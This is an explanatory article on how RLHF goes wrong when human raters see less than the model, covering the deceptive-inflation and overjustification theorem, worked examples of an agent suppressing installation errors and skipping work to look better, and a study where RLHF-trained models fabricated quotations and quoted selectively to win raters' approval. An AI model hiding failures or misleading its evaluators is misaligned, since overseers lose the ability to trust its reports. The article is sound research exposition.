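# Human feedback when raters see inputs differently from the model

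## What the rater, the model and the reward model each see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers have used it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, among others. The person who judges (the rater) and the system in training often have different information about the same case, and training can then reward something the rater never wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes an early example, in which raters watched video of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. The hand settled between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, which solved that particular problem.

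The post reports this as an anecdote, without figures, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the mechanism is clear enough. The raters wanted the right thing and pressed the buttons they meant to, but they misjudged depth because the picture didn't show it.

### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind that post, describes three processes that run in parallel. The policy, which is the model being trained to choose actions, acts in its environment. A rater compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and, for each pair, picks the better clip, declares a tie or says the two can't be compared. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that fit the rater's choices, and the policy learns to get high scores.

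Developers use a reward model because policies need far more feedback than people can give. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, OpenAI needed about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Developers can also replace the human rater with a model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes language models that grade transcripts in OpenAI's training and produce scores that feed into the reward. These graders are raters too, and they also have a limited view.

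Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Write G(a) for the return of a course of action a, meaning the total true value of everything in it. The usual assumption is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × (G(a) − G(b))), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. The number β sets how closely the rater's choices follow value. When β is near zero, the rater picks each option about half the time, and when it is large, the rater nearly always picks the better one. Suppose one attempt is worth 3, another is worth 1, and β is 1. The rater then prefers the better attempt with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. If β is 0.5, the probability drops to about 0.73. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

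Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer returns from raters' choices. If raters choose a over b 88 times in 100, and β is 1, the return of a must exceed that of b by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible sequence of events, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't change which policy is best. So RLHF recovers what the rater values if the rater chooses according to the formula and sees everything that value depends on.

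The robot hand example does not meet that condition. If a real grasp and a well-placed hover produce the same picture, raters pick each one half the time, so the reward model learns a reward difference of ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Collecting ten times as many labels only makes this wrong estimate more precise. If hovering is easier to learn, the reward does nothing to steer training toward grasping.

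### State, observation and belief

Lang and colleagues analyse such cases with three terms. The state is the actual situation, which here means the positions of the hand and the ball in three dimensions. An observation is the part or image of the state that someone receives, such as the camera's flat picture. A belief is the set of probabilities the rater assigns to the possible states after seeing the observation, perhaps 90 percent that the hand is holding the ball and 10 percent that it's merely in front. The rater then chooses by the return they expect under that belief, called the apparent return, which replaces G in the formula.

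Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that two histories can end in the same observation and still support different beliefs. Someone who saw the fingers close round the ball five seconds ago should expect something different from someone who saw them slide past it, even if both are now looking at identical frames. A reward model that scores only the current frame must give both cases the same score.

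How literally to take "belief" is debatable. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it is unrealistic to assume that people hold probabilities over whole sequences of states. They propose that a rater thinks in features, such as the ball being in the hand or the proof being correct, and believes each is present to some degree. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent for the robot hand, but they differ when the features are hard for a rater to judge even with the whole case in view.

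The rater, the policy and the reward model can each receive or perceive different information about the same case, and any such difference is an observation mismatch. In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, the policy has the full state and only the rater's view is partial. In the 2017 robot experiments, the contractors who served as raters watched video clips, while the reward model scored the simulator's observations and the robot's actions.

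### Four kinds of mismatch

The rater may see less than the model. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a ChatGPT user gives a thumbs up or down to an answer without having seen the web pages that the model read to write it. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) dealt with a mild form of the problem. The standard rewards for its robot tasks include a penalty for large torques in the joints, but raters can't see torque in a video clip, so the researchers removed the penalty. That's a fair solution when the part of the goal that raters can't see is dispensable. The researchers also told contractors to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one that had swung off the side of the screen, a rule that rewards keeping the pendulum in view.

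In other cases the rater has more information than the model, and may mark down a response that was reasonable given what the model had. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer while comparing two anonymous responses, and judged mainly on correctness. They were auditing results, not producing training labels, and the extra information is useful for an audit. If a developer trained on labels made this way, the policy could be penalized for missing facts it had no way to obtain.

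The rater and the policy can also receive the same input but represent it differently. Suppose a driver brakes because they are tracking a cyclist at the kerb. A passenger looking through the same windscreen treats the cyclist as background, so they find the braking clumsy. The simplified picture of the street that the passenger uses to judge the driving is their construal of it. Lang and Forré's formal model allows for this, because a rater who observes the entire course of events may still be mistaken about its features.

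In the remaining kind, the reward model may receive something other than what the rater judged. A restaurant owner has a similar problem when trying to explain guests' star ratings from their bills alone. The guests also rated the noise and the waiter, but the owner may conclude that expensive wine makes people happy. In the Atari games of the 2017 experiments, raters judged clips of one to two seconds, while the reward model computed each moment's score from the four latest observations. Anything that took longer than four observations to become apparent could sway the rater, but the reward model could account for its effect only through what those four observations contained.

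These kinds can occur together. The ChatGPT user who never saw the web pages received less than the model did, but has far more information about what they wanted the answer for.

### Random error, values and the rater's own condition

Raters also make ordinary mistakes. The 2017 paper allowed for them by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 in the earlier example to 0.84 and caps even the most lopsided comparison at 0.95. Such mistakes increase the number of labels needed. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of flawless labels computed from the true score. Often they matched a flawless set 40 percent smaller, and the researchers gave human error as one possible explanation. In Qbert, flawless labels eventually brought the policy close to the performance of ordinary training on the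 true reward, but with human labels it never got past the first level. The researchers guessed, from a single run with human labels, that this was because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. If they're right, the results illustrate that more labels compensate for random mistakes but don't help when a clip omits what the rater needs to see.

Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Lang and colleagues exclude this by design, with a single rater whose reward function never changes. In real data, differences in values are mixed with differences in what raters can see, and the natural way to separate them is to consider how raters would judge if they saw everything. If a rater's verdict changes after seeing the missing part, the limited view was the problem, whereas two raters who still disagree after seeing everything may want different things.

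Even then, more mundane explanations have to be ruled out. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a separate model to each annotator's safety labels to distinguish operational failures and ambiguous instructions from real differences in priorities. In its human data, people judge whether a chatbot's reply to a hostile prompt is safe. A polite refusal should count as safe, however vile the request. If an annotator marks the refusal unsafe, the label alone doesn't show whether they have strict values or judged the prompt instead of the reply.

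A rater's condition, such as mood and attention, can also change while what they see and what they value stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit for this. "State" here means the rater's condition, not the state of the world. The paper defines a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in that condition, caused by the work and the pressures around it. The shift becomes a rater state confound when the recorded label reflects the rater's condition instead of a stable judgement of the output. When raters who work under the same conditions shift together, the result is correlated rater state bias.

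In their illustration, strain affects 20 percent of the labels and raises the chance of choosing a soothing response by 15 percentage points in each of those. The overall preference for that response rises by 3 points, from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward model's score gap moves by about 0.12. This small change has a larger effect on the policy, which optimises against the score under a penalty for straying from its starting point. By their formula, with the penalty's strength set at 0.1, the odds of the soothing response over its rival rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3.

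The shift averages 3 points no matter how many raters contribute. Correlation between raters makes it harder to measure. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All of these inputs are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that the effect has occurred in RLHF, so for now it's a hypothesis with a test plan. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Like observation mismatch, the effect would push labels in one direction, so averaging wouldn't remove it. The remedies differ, though, because a better camera angle won't help an exhausted rater. The two can also overlap, since attention is part of a rater's condition and a tired rater who stops noticing the cyclist now construes the street differently.

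### A colour-blind rater and a hurried one

Suppose a rater who can't tell red from green judges a line chart in which the model has swapped the red and green series. This case fits better with raters who receive less information than the model, even though the full image file reached the rater's screen. A rater receives less when two states that differ in value give them the same observation, and the correct and swapped charts look identical to this person however hard they try to tell them apart. The information is lost in the eye instead of the camera. Dashed and dotted lines would restore it for this rater, as the white lines did for depth.

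It also matters whether the rater knows about the limitation. In the 2017 method, a rater could mark two clips as impossible to compare, which kept the pair out of the training data. If a colour-blind rater who knows about the problem does this, the developer loses only one label. A rater who doesn't know will confidently give a wrong answer, as the raters of the robot hand did.

The other hard case is a rater who has all of a forty-page document but only three minutes to read it. Raters are commonly short of time, and the 2017 contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair of clips. Lang and Forré distinguish lacking access to what happened from lacking the capacity to work out its features, and this rater seems to have full access. But if the rater reads only the first ten pages, the other thirty don't affect the judgement. The rater will miss an error on page 31, just as raters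 missed the gap between hand and ball that the camera didn't show. The effect on what training rewards is the same as if the rater had never received the unread pages.

Another hour with the document would reveal the error, whereas another hour with the clip would not have revealed the depth. In cases like the document, a developer can therefore measure the damage by giving a sample of raters more time and counting the verdicts that change. This check may not work when raters lack competence, as in Lang and Forré's example of missing capacity, where someone is shown a mathematical proof but can't tell whether it's correct. Even with every page and a free week, that reader may not change their verdict. They lack a way of representing the proof that would make the mistake visible, so this example belongs with cases where raters see the same input differently.

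## What training rewards when the rater sees only part

When raters judge from a partial view, the reward model learns how good each course of events looks to them, and training then favours the policy that looks best. Lang and colleagues showed that if this policy is worse than the one the raters would want, the raters must either overestimate it more than the better policy or underestimate it less. They call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

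Their main example is an AI agent that installs software by typing commands into a terminal. The rater reads only the log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message there, but the agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages. So if the log doesn't mention a package, either the agent never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and suppressed the error.

### What the reward model learns

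Write s for a whole course of events, G(s) for its true return and O(s) for what the rater observes of it. Lang and colleagues assume for their main result that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same observation. Different events can still share an observation, as with the two explanations of the silent log. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after observing o. The return they expect is then

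(B·G)(o) = the sum, over every possible s, of B(s | o) × G(s).

The rater's choices follow the usual formula, with this expected return in place of G. Standard RLHF runs the formula in reverse as if the rater had seen everything, so it takes (B·G)(O(s)) − (B·G)(O(s′)) for the gap in true return between two courses of events, s and s′. Up to a constant added to everything, the learned return is therefore

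G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

This is the apparent return. The choices fit the standard formula perfectly, so checking how well the reward model predicts the rater's labels will not reveal a problem. A developer who knew B could account for it when fitting the reward model, although some ambiguity about G might remain.

A policy usually leads to different events each time it runs, so its value is an average. The average true return of policy π is J(π), and its average apparent return is J_obs(π). With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs.

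### Overestimation and underestimation

For a single run, the rater's overestimation error is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and their underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). At most one of these is positive. Their averages over a policy's runs are Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), which can both be positive because the rater may overestimate some runs and underestimate others.

Both definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

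- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The rater overestimates π more, and π looks better.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The rater underestimates π less, but π is truly worse.

Neither definition includes intention. Lang and colleagues borrow a philosophical account that defines deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can meet that definition without any plan to mislead, simply because training pushed it toward whatever scored well.

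Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it takes time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps. If the student goes through every detail for the full hour, the advisor gets a more accurate picture of the work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

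### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a policy with the highest true value and π_obs a policy with the highest apparent value. By the theorem, if π_obs has a lower true value than π*, and π* does not also have the highest apparent value, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to π*.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any s, the apparent return equals the true return plus any overestimation, minus any underestimation. Averaging over what a policy does gives

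J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Now compare the two policies. π_obs looks at least as good as π* and is truly worse, so the gap between apparent and true value, J_obs − J, is larger for π_obs. By the equation above, that gap is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. Rearranging,

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

The two brackets have a positive sum, so at least one of them must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, the rater overestimates π_obs more than π*, and since π_obs also looks better, this is deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, the rater underestimates π_obs less than π*, and since π_obs is truly worse, this is overjustification. The condition that π* doesn't look best rules out ties. If both policies looked equally good, the errors would still shift, but π_obs wouldn't look strictly better, which is a requirement for deceptive inflation.

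*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. The rater's net error in favour of π_obs must exceed their net error in favour of π* by at least the true value lost. If training on partial views lowers true value by 10 points, the rater's average error must favour π_obs by at least 10 points more than it favours π*. If the rater's average error never exceeds 2 points in either direction for any policy, the loss can't be more than 4 points.

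The argument assumes only that one policy looks at least as good as another but is actually worse, so it applies to any such pair, including two checkpoints from the same training run. If a week of training raises apparent value and lowers true value, then overestimation rose or underestimation fell during that week.

A partial view doesn't always do damage. The policy that looks best may also be the best, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Overestimation alone also doesn't mean that training selected a suboptimal action. Lang and colleagues construct small examples of every combination. The selected action can be better or worse than it seems, and either optimal or not. In one example, training selects an action that the rater underestimates and passes over a better one because it looks the same as a disastrous one.

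### Hiding a failed installation

In the software example, the agent should install graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards, worth 10. A CUDA failure that shows in the log loses 5 points. A hidden failure loses 5 + r points, where r is how much the rater minds the concealment.

Let p be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log confirms the drivers and has nothing about CUDA. They give the remaining 1 − p to the possibility that the agent stopped after the drivers, which costs nothing. A hidden failure therefore looks like a cost of p(5 + r), whereas a logged one looks like exactly what it is, a cost of 5. A successful installation shows up in the log either way, so suppressing errors only changes how failures look. It improves the agent's apparent value when p(5 +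 r) < 5, or

p < 5/(5 + r).

If r is 1, the rater would have to be more than 5/6 (about 83 percent) sure that silence means a hidden failure before honest logging looked better. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and p = 0.5, a hidden failure carries a penalty of 6 but looks to the rater like a penalty of 3.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | Apparent value |
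|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation. This policy loses half a point of true value but gains a full point of apparent value, so the rater overestimates it by 1.5 points.

The threshold falls as r rises. If a rater minds concealment a great deal, with r at 20, a suspicion of only 0.2 is enough for training to reward honesty over concealment. In this version of the example, telling raters to be suspicious of silent logs would therefore work.

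If CUDA has less than a one in three chance of installing, an attempt loses points on average, and the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The log then shows nothing about CUDA. If the agent instead attempts the installation with errors suppressed, the rater sees that same log when it fails and a visible success when it works. The attempt therefore looks better on average than stopping, however strongly the rater suspects hidden errors. Lang and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF can't find the right policy in this case, as long as the installation has any chance of success.

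What training selects instead depends on the rater. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1, r is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 0.9. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4 because they are nearly sure that the agent is hiding something. Trying CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. The rater values trying with errors suppressed slightly lower, at about −2.9. Training therefore selects an agent that openly attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten. Compared with stopping, average underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0, but true value falls from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. If the rater's suspicion were below 5/6, training would select an agent that hides its failures.

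### Paying to be seen succeeding

In the other installation example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful install leaves nothing in the log. The agent can also ask for verbose output, which produces a long log that the rater would prefer not to read.

Measured from the point where Python is installed, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, a failure −1, and skipping NumPy 0. The rater's trust, t, is the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. A quiet success and a skipped installation both leave such a log, so the rater values each at 5t. The next table uses r = 1 and a success probability of one half.

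| After installing Python, the agent | True value | Apparent value, t = 0.1 | Apparent value, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs it with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs it with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Default logging is the best policy. A distrustful rater, with t at 0.1, underestimates its value by 2.25 points on average, so training selects verbose logging, and the agent gives up half a point of true value on average to provide proof the rater didn't want. A trusting rater, with t at 0.9, gives the agent most of the credit for NumPy whether or not the agent installs it, so training selects an agent that skips the installation. The policy that training selects changes at t = 0.3.

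Training never selects default logging, and the rater's level of trust only affects which wrong policy it selects instead. With default logging, a successful attempt looks the same to the rater as skipping, but a failed attempt is visible, so skipping always looks better.

Relative to default logging, the lazy agent's choice to skip NumPy meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It is deceptive inflation because the rater overestimates the agent by 4.5 points and it looks better. It is also overjustification because it reduces both underestimation and true value, which is all the definition requires. Default logging has an average underestimation of 0.25 because the rater slightly undervalues each quiet success, while an agent that skips NumPy has no successes to undervalue, so its underestimation is zero. This agent has justified nothing, so the formal definition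 of overjustification is broader than the PhD student's over-explaining.

These incentives apply to luck as well as to the agent's own successes and failures. In another example from Lang and colleagues, chance decides where an episode begins, and one starting point is very bad. The policy can give up a small reward to make the bad start look like a better one, and training favours doing so. If the starting point is very good instead, training favours revealing it, even when that means giving up a small reward.

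Lang and colleagues also ran the training for both installation examples, using a simulated rater whose choice probabilities came from the formula. In the driver example, the learned policy switched between hiding and logging exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results mostly matched the theory too, but in four settings the agent chose verbose logging where the theory predicted it would skip NumPy. This is probably because the reward model added up fixed scores for each state, and no set of such scores can exactly reproduce the apparent returns in the NumPy example. These runs check the algebra, but finding out how people read silent logs takes experiments with human raters.

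### Observations that vary by chance

The result that RLHF learns G_obs assumes that observations are deterministic. Log files and screenshots are the same each time someone opens them, but a rater may read them closely one time and skim them the next, so what the rater takes in varies by chance.

Suppose a rater reads carefully half the time and skims the other half. Agent run A looks worth 4 when they read carefully and 0 when they skim, so its average apparent return is 2. Run B always looks worth 0. With β = 1, the rater prefers A to B 98 percent of the time when reading carefully and 50 percent when skimming, or 74 percent overall. Standard RLHF converts 74 percent into a gap of about 1.05, roughly half the correct figure of 2. Run C always looks worth 1.5. Based on comparisons with B, C ranks above A, with a score of 1.5 to A's 1.05. But when the rater compares A and C directly, they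 prefer A about 55 percent of the time.

No single set of returns fits all three comparisons, so what the reward model learns depends on which pairs the developer collected. If apparent return means an average over the possible observations, the equation linking apparent value, true value and the two errors still holds, but the claim that training maximises apparent value does not. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where what raters notice varies by chance, but this variation does not make those cases safe.

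### A belief that does not follow the policy

In the formula for G_obs, the belief B stays fixed while the policy changes, but how suspicious the rater should be depends on what the agent tends to do. If the agent always tries CUDA and always suppresses errors, every log that confirms the drivers and omits CUDA conceals a failure, so the right value of p is 1. For a rater who knew this, the agent's apparent value would equal its true value of 3, and honest logging would look better.

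Lang and colleagues prove in general that J_obs equals J for every policy if the rater knows the exact policy, understands how the environment works and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. On seeing an observation, such a rater gives each possible course of events a probability equal to how often it occurs among all the cases where this policy leads to that observation. Averaging over the observations recovers the true frequencies, so the rater's average expected return equals the average true return. Such a rater could even grade without seeing any observations, by calculating what the policy achieves on average.

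The rater can still misjudge individual runs. Suppose an agent stops after the drivers in 50 of 100 runs and tries CUDA with errors suppressed in the other 50, succeeding in 25. The 75 logs that don't mention CUDA come from 50 honest stops and 25 hidden failures, so an ideal rater sets p to one third. With r at 1, the rater values each of these logs at −1, although the honest stops are worth 1 and the hidden failures −5. All 75 values are therefore wrong, but their average is correct.

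RLHF, however, stores these judgements in a reward model and then changes the policy. Suppose the developer trains on those 100 runs, along with a few in which the agent logged a failure openly. The reward model scores a success at 11, a logged failure at −4 and a silent log at −1. An agent that always tries CUDA and logs its errors scores 3.5 on average, and one that always suppresses them scores 5. Training therefore moves the policy towards suppression, whose true value is 3. The rater's labels were perfectly calibrated when they were given, but became outdated as soon as the policy began to change.

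Fresh labels would help, because a rater who knew that the agent now suppresses every error would raise p to 1. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this back-and-forth evaluator–policy co-adaptation, in which each improvement to the evaluator changes the environment that the policy learns to navigate. In the installation example, the process might never settle. Once the agent logs every error, logs with hidden failures stop appearing, and the rater has no new evidence to keep their suspicion above 5/6. If it drops below that, suppressing errors will again earn more reward than logging them. Real raters fall somewhere between holding a fixed belief and knowing the policy perfectly, so the damage depends partly on how quickly they adjust their suspicion when the policy changes.

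### Other ways of choosing

Researchers call a rater who follows the choice formula Boltzmann-rational. People don't calculate expected returns over possible courses of events, and Lang and colleagues accept that the assumption is false. But they call it optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those a Boltzmann-rational rater would cause.

They support this with an example that holds however the rater chooses. In a version about repairs, the agent can leave a machine alone, repair it or carry out a sham repair. A real repair is the best choice, but occasionally it fails and leaves the machine as if nobody had touched it. The rater can't tell a real repair from a sham. If the rater favours machines that look repaired, the sham wins, because it always produces that look. If the rater favours machines that look untouched, leaving the machine alone wins. The real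 repair never comes out ahead, because no rule for choosing can respond to a difference the rater can't see.

The proof of the theorem requires only a true return and an apparent return for each course of events, and it doesn't matter how the rater arrived at the apparent one. It therefore also applies to the feature-based raters of Lang and Forré, whose apparent return is the sum of the features' values, weighted by belief. This includes raters who see everything but misjudge the features.

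### Limited data and limited training

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent return of every course of events. But real datasets cover only a small part of what a policy might do, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Its mistakes there are a separate source of error, unrelated to what raters can see, and could push the policy in any direction.

Scarce data or a short training run can also protect the developer by accident. An agent can't be rewarded for suppressing an error message if it never tries to. Training may then produce a policy that falls well short of the one that looks best, and the theorem as stated doesn't describe such a policy. The comparison between two checkpoints still applies, provided that apparent value means the rater's own expectation and not the reward model's flawed estimate of it.

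### Observations that depend on actions

Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the agent does. In the installation example, they handle concealment by treating a failure with suppressed errors and a logged failure as different states. They deliberately leave out agents that report on their own work, such as an AI asset manager that falsely tells its client that the portfolio is growing.

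This restriction is easy to lift. Li and colleagues define the observation as a function of the whole interaction, including actions, and their version of the result has the same form. The proof does not depend on how an observation came about. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) also lets the human's observation depend on the AI's action, in a setting where a human and an assistant act in the same environment.

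The belief does change. The asset manager's client has to decide how far to trust the report, just as the rater had to decide what a silent log meant. If the client takes the report at face value, a false report of growth looks like real growth and makes the policy appear more valuable.

### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the rater's choices, a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced under the name DPO. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF for language models, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. For a reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, the best policy has a known form:

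π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Here r(x, y) is a reward, unlike the concealment cost r above, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ × log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ × log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the rater compares two of them. The difference in reward then depends only on how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference policy. DPO puts this difference into the standard choice formula and adjusts the policy to make the rater's recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy replaces the separate reward model, but DPO still assumes that choices reflect true returns.

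Suppose CUDA can't be installed on a particular machine, and the rater compares two failed attempts, one with the error logged and one with it suppressed. If concealment makes a failure 1 point worse for the rater, the true returns are −4 and −5, including the point for the drivers. With a suspicion of 0.5, the rater estimates them as −4 and −2, and if β is 1, prefers the suppressed failure 88 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent with a full view. If τ is also 1, DPO with unlimited labels multiplies the reference policy's odds of suppression over logging by about 7.4, compared with about 0.37 if the labels came from a full view.

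Lang and colleagues extend their theorem to DPO using *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), which does what DPO does but for tasks with many steps. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to the best policy for the reward function that most closely fits the rater's choices, apart from a regularisation term that keeps the rewards from growing without limit. If the rater judged from partial views, the reward function that fits most closely is the one that gives the apparent return.

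The theorem compares policies that maximise J and J_obs outright, however, and DPO includes the penalty. A short calculation covers most of the difference. Write K(π) for the size of the penalty before multiplying by τ. Let π₁ be the best penalised policy according to the apparent return, and π₀ the best according to the true return. Each is at least as good as the other by its own standard:

J_obs(π₁) − τK(π₁) ≥ J_obs(π₀) − τK(π₀)

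J(π₀) − τK(π₀) ≥ J(π₁) − τK(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves

J_obs(π₁) − J(π₁) ≥ J_obs(π₀) − J(π₀).

So the rater's net error in favour of π₁ is at least as large as that in favour of π₀. When it is strictly larger, overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. The remaining conditions in the two definitions may fail, since π₁ can look slightly worse than π₀ if it is close enough to the reference policy to compensate. The same calculation applies to RLHF with a separate reward model and a penalty.

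## Evidence that approval can rise while correctness does not

The installation examples derive what training rewards from an assumed rule for how raters choose. Finding out whether real people approve more wrong answers after such training requires an experiment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. People judged the models' work before and after RLHF, and approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved. A later re-examination of the code found that the question-answering model and its reward model had lacked most of the text they needed, which changes what the result is evidence for.

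### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues needed tasks where they could check correctness without relying on the raters. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answers. The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

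The programming experiment used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each one, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

The question-answering model started from Llama-2-7B and the programming model from DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The researchers first trained each model to imitate example solutions, which produced a baseline, and then trained it with RLHF.

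The paper distinguishes three rewards: the oracle reward is correctness, the human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward is an automatic score that stands in for that person. The policy learns only from the training reward, so any effect on real raters has to carry over from the automatic score.

The researchers tried two training rewards for question answering. One came from a task-specific reward model, which was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study of AI debate, where the judges had no time limit. The other came from a general reward model, which was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

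The researchers had too few human labels for programming to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests during training. This crude score correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, not far below the correlation of 0.63 between raters. Full correctness correlated less with the raters' verdicts, at 0.49.

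### What the raters approved

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the question-answering model, with the passage on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Each task covered 250 questions. Raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct on a five-step scale, and anything above 50 percent counted as approval.

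| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

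The other two columns show whether the extra approval went to right or wrong outputs. Approving one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the raters' error rate, while approving one more right output raises approval and lowers errors. If correctness stays the same, half the sum of the two changes is therefore the increase in approved wrong outputs. For programming, half the sum of 14.3 and 14.4 is about 14 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, raters approved wrong answers in about 11 more cases per hundred and right answers in about 5 fewer. These figures are rough because correctness did change a little, but by Lang and colleagues' definition all three cases look like deceptive inflation relative to the baseline.

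Even before RLHF, the question-answering raters made errors over 40 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, their error rate rose above 50 percent.

The error rate rose for 71 percent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general one and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible raters don't account for the result. A test of the average increase gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the programming result, which rests on ten people, is the least secure statistically. Raters also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes for both question-answering models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the baseline's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

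### How wrong answers got through

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but raters found the trained version's inventions more convincing. For one question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with a supposed quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The baseline's fabrications were sometimes nonsense or unrelated to the answer it chose. It also contradicted itself. One of its arguments began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which gave the rater an easy reason to reject it. The trained model stuck to its answer, and its mistakes in reasoning were harder to spot.

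It also selectively quoted real fragments of the passage. A rater who looks up such a quotation will find it and may take that as confirmation.

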